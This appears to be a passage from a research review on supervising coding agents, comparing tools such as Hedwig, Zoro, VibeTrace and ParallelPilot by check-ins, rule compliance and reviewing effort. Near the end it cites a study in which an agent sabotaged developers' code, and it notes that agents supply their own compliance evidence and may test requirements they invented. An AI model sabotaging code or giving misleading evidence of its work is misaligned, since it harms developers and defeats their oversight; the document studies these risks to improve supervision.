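Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks according to the developer's past decisions. It divides the developer's instructions into firm limits and preferences. A program outside the model enforces the limits, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder. The model receives the preferences as advice when they are relevant to the task. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar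 ones. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig lists them for later inspection, and those below 0.20 need approval.

Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only with simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive. They trained it on 20 invented decisions from each developer and had it carry out two small tasks. They compared it with Claude Code, which received each developer's preferences as written rules. Another AI model judged which of the 11 changes needed approval.

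| Simulated developer | System | Necessary check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written rules | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written rules | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code missed two changes that its written rules specifically required it to raise. Hedwig caught them, but also asked more often than either developer wanted. At 2 minutes per check-in, the cautious developer spends 12 minutes on Hedwig's questions and 4 on Claude Code's. If a wrong change takes 20 minutes to fix, the extra 8 minutes are worthwhile only if each of the two missed changes had more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Shukla and colleagues put an unnecessary check-in at two seconds, which would make Hedwig the better choice at almost any error rate. That may be enough time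 to press a key, but judging a code change takes longer.

The test ran each condition once, so the counts may change with repetition. The simulation also didn't cover one risk of learning from approvals. If a tired user approves everything, her record will look like that of someone who trusts the agent, and Hedwig may ask her less. Hedwig records how carefully she reviews changes, which could limit this problem. She can also withdraw its permission for one kind of change without resetting the rest.

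### Enforcing written rules with Zoro

Agents often fail to follow rules that users have written down, but automatic checks helped in the *TellOnce* experiment. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach into a tool that works with several coding agents. The tool attaches the user's rules to the steps of the agent's plan where they apply. For each strict rule, the agent has to submit evidence that it complied, such as the relevant code or a test result, before a program lets it mark the step as complete.

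The researchers gave an agent nine programming tasks under four conditions, in 36 sessions. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were only in a file, 68% when Zoro added them to the plan, and 80% when it also had to submit evidence. The features were about equally complete in all conditions, with no significant differences. The full version used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the computing cost.

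Compliance rose most for rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action, going from 35% to 87%. For rules about the code itself, it rose from 59% to 75%. This is some evidence that a program can make an agent ask at set moments without retraining. It doesn't show that the agent can recognise an unclear request that no rule covers.

Twelve experienced developers also tried Zoro on two tasks each. Between the tasks they rewrote 13 rules that the agent had misapplied, and it then applied 12 of them correctly. One rule prohibited exposing personal information, so the agent left out a customer identifier that the developer needed. She added a list of what did and didn't count as personal.

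This second study had no comparison condition, so it can't show whether Zoro reduced supervision. Several participants felt they could check less, but five reported more mental effort because they had a lot to read and had to switch between two programs. Checking less is also risky because the agent supplies its own evidence. One participant said that with proof of compliance there was no need to look inside the code. Ma and colleagues warn that such evidence is not a guarantee and may give users false confidence.

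### Reading and redirecting a run with VibeTrace

When something goes wrong, the user has to find the step that caused it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which shows an agent's actions as a branching diagram with failed steps in red. The user can return to an earlier step and start a new branch from there with a new instruction, keeping the work that was already correct.

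Twenty people experienced with coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, half with VibeTrace's diagram and half with an ordinary text log. They answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. This is a larger improvement than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their new display, but the tasks were different. The quiz is better evidence about diagnosing a known problem than about discovering one, because the questions told participants what to look for, whereas a user at work first has to suspect that something is wrong.

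The evidence on steering comes from eight expert users and has no comparison condition. One asked for an app that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to the point just before it began building, which kept their earlier discussion of the app's features, and told it to settle the design with him first. VibeTrace then turned the correction into a reusable instruction, and in his next project the agent asked about the design before starting.

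In this case the agent learned to ask after a single correction, which could save the user from repeating it. But the instruction applies whenever the visual style isn't settled, so the agent may also ask about designs he doesn't care about. Yan and colleagues didn't measure how often such questions were useful.

In one test, agents used instructions learned from 30 coding tasks on 20 others. The success rate rose from 65% to 68% over five runs, and the computing cost fell by 15.5%. The rise amounts to three more successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance. A program supplied all the feedback, so the test doesn't show how much correcting a real user would have to do.

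### Supervising several agents with ParallelPilot

Someone who runs several agents also has to divide up the work, remember what each agent is doing and notice when one needs her input. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for this work. It suggests which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

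Sixteen developers at one company used ParallelPilot for one small project and their usual kind of setup for another. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Reported effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
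| Reported control over agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Reported success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first four differences are statistically significant, but the differences in control and in redirecting agents are not. Trust in the agents' output didn't change significantly either, and nine participants found the work equally easy to verify with both setups.

The 63% rise in speed doesn't include time for reviewing the code or merging it into the project, because participants didn't have to do either. A task took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and about 2.2 minutes with it. If each task also needed 5 minutes of review, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the rise in speed would fall to about 20%.

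Better summaries may also make review harder. Some participants said switching between agents by hand had forced them to remember what each one was doing. With ParallelPilot they thought more about overall progress and less about the details, and one participant became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Long and colleagues therefore recommend that such tools let users return quickly from the summary to the code and the decisions behind it.

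### Comfort and measured effort

Most people who tried these tools liked them. Fourteen of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup, 15 of 16 found it easier to give feedback on a plan with Waypoint, and all 12 participants in the Zoro study said they would use a system like it in their daily work. People may reasonably prefer a tool that doesn't save time if, for instance, it makes the work less confusing or gives them more say. But participants knew which tool the researchers had built, and most tried it for only an hour or two.

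None of these studies measured a user's total working time from the first request to an accepted result in a real project. The closest measurements cover only parts of that time. People answered questions about a run faster with VibeTrace and finished tasks faster with ParallelPilot, but spent longer on plans with Waypoint. A fair test of supervision burden would have people use a tool for several weeks, total the time they spent planning, answering questions, reviewing and repairing, and count the faults they missed.

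### Checks that need no human attention

Automatic tests, format checks and reviews by another agent can replace some human checking. In the 16 Waypoint plans, an agent could check 161 of the 210 acceptance criteria by running a command or a test. The other 49, about a quarter, needed human judgement, for instance on how a page looked. Some participants in the Zoro study doubted that code samples and tests were enough to check appearance or speed.

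Automatic tests save time only if they cover what the user would otherwise check herself. All 48 programs in the Waypoint experiment passed every test the researchers had written for the requested features. But one program included only the server work and lacked the planned changes to the website and mobile app, so a user who relied on the tests would have accepted an unfinished feature.

If the agent misunderstood the request, its own tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding, as when Codex tested for a requirement that it had added itself. Tests written by the user avoid this but take her time. A test that takes 30 minutes to write and shortens each review by 3 minutes has saved as much time as it took after ten reviews, so writing one makes sense for recurring work but rarely for a single job.

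Review by a second agent can help in a similar way. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, 20 of them faulty, and the user spends ten minutes reviewing each one and catches 60% of the faults. Reviewing is worthwhile if a missed fault would waste more than about 83 minutes. If a second agent finds 16 of the faults and the first agent repairs them, four faulty results remain. The user's review is then worthwhile only if a missed fault would waste more than about 417 minutes. For many tasks, the user could check a sample instead of every result.

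If the second agent reports its findings to the user instead, she gains much less. Suppose it flags the 16 faulty results and eight good ones. If she reads all 24 reports and reviews the other 76 results, she still has 100 results to look at. The reports may help her find faults faster, but she also has to work out which reports are false alarms.

The calculation is too optimistic if both agents tend to overlook the same faults, or if the four remaining faults are harder for a person to spot than the others. The user can't tell whether either is true from the second agent's reports, because they list only the faults it found. She has to recheck some of the results it passed, at least until she knows how many faults it misses.

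Warnings may also fail to change what people do. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% didn't notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. When a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. A program that blocks the change doesn't depend on people heeding warnings, but each false alarm holds up good work until somebody overrides it. Blocking therefore suits rules that a program can check exactly, such as Hedwig's ban on changing files in a protected folder.
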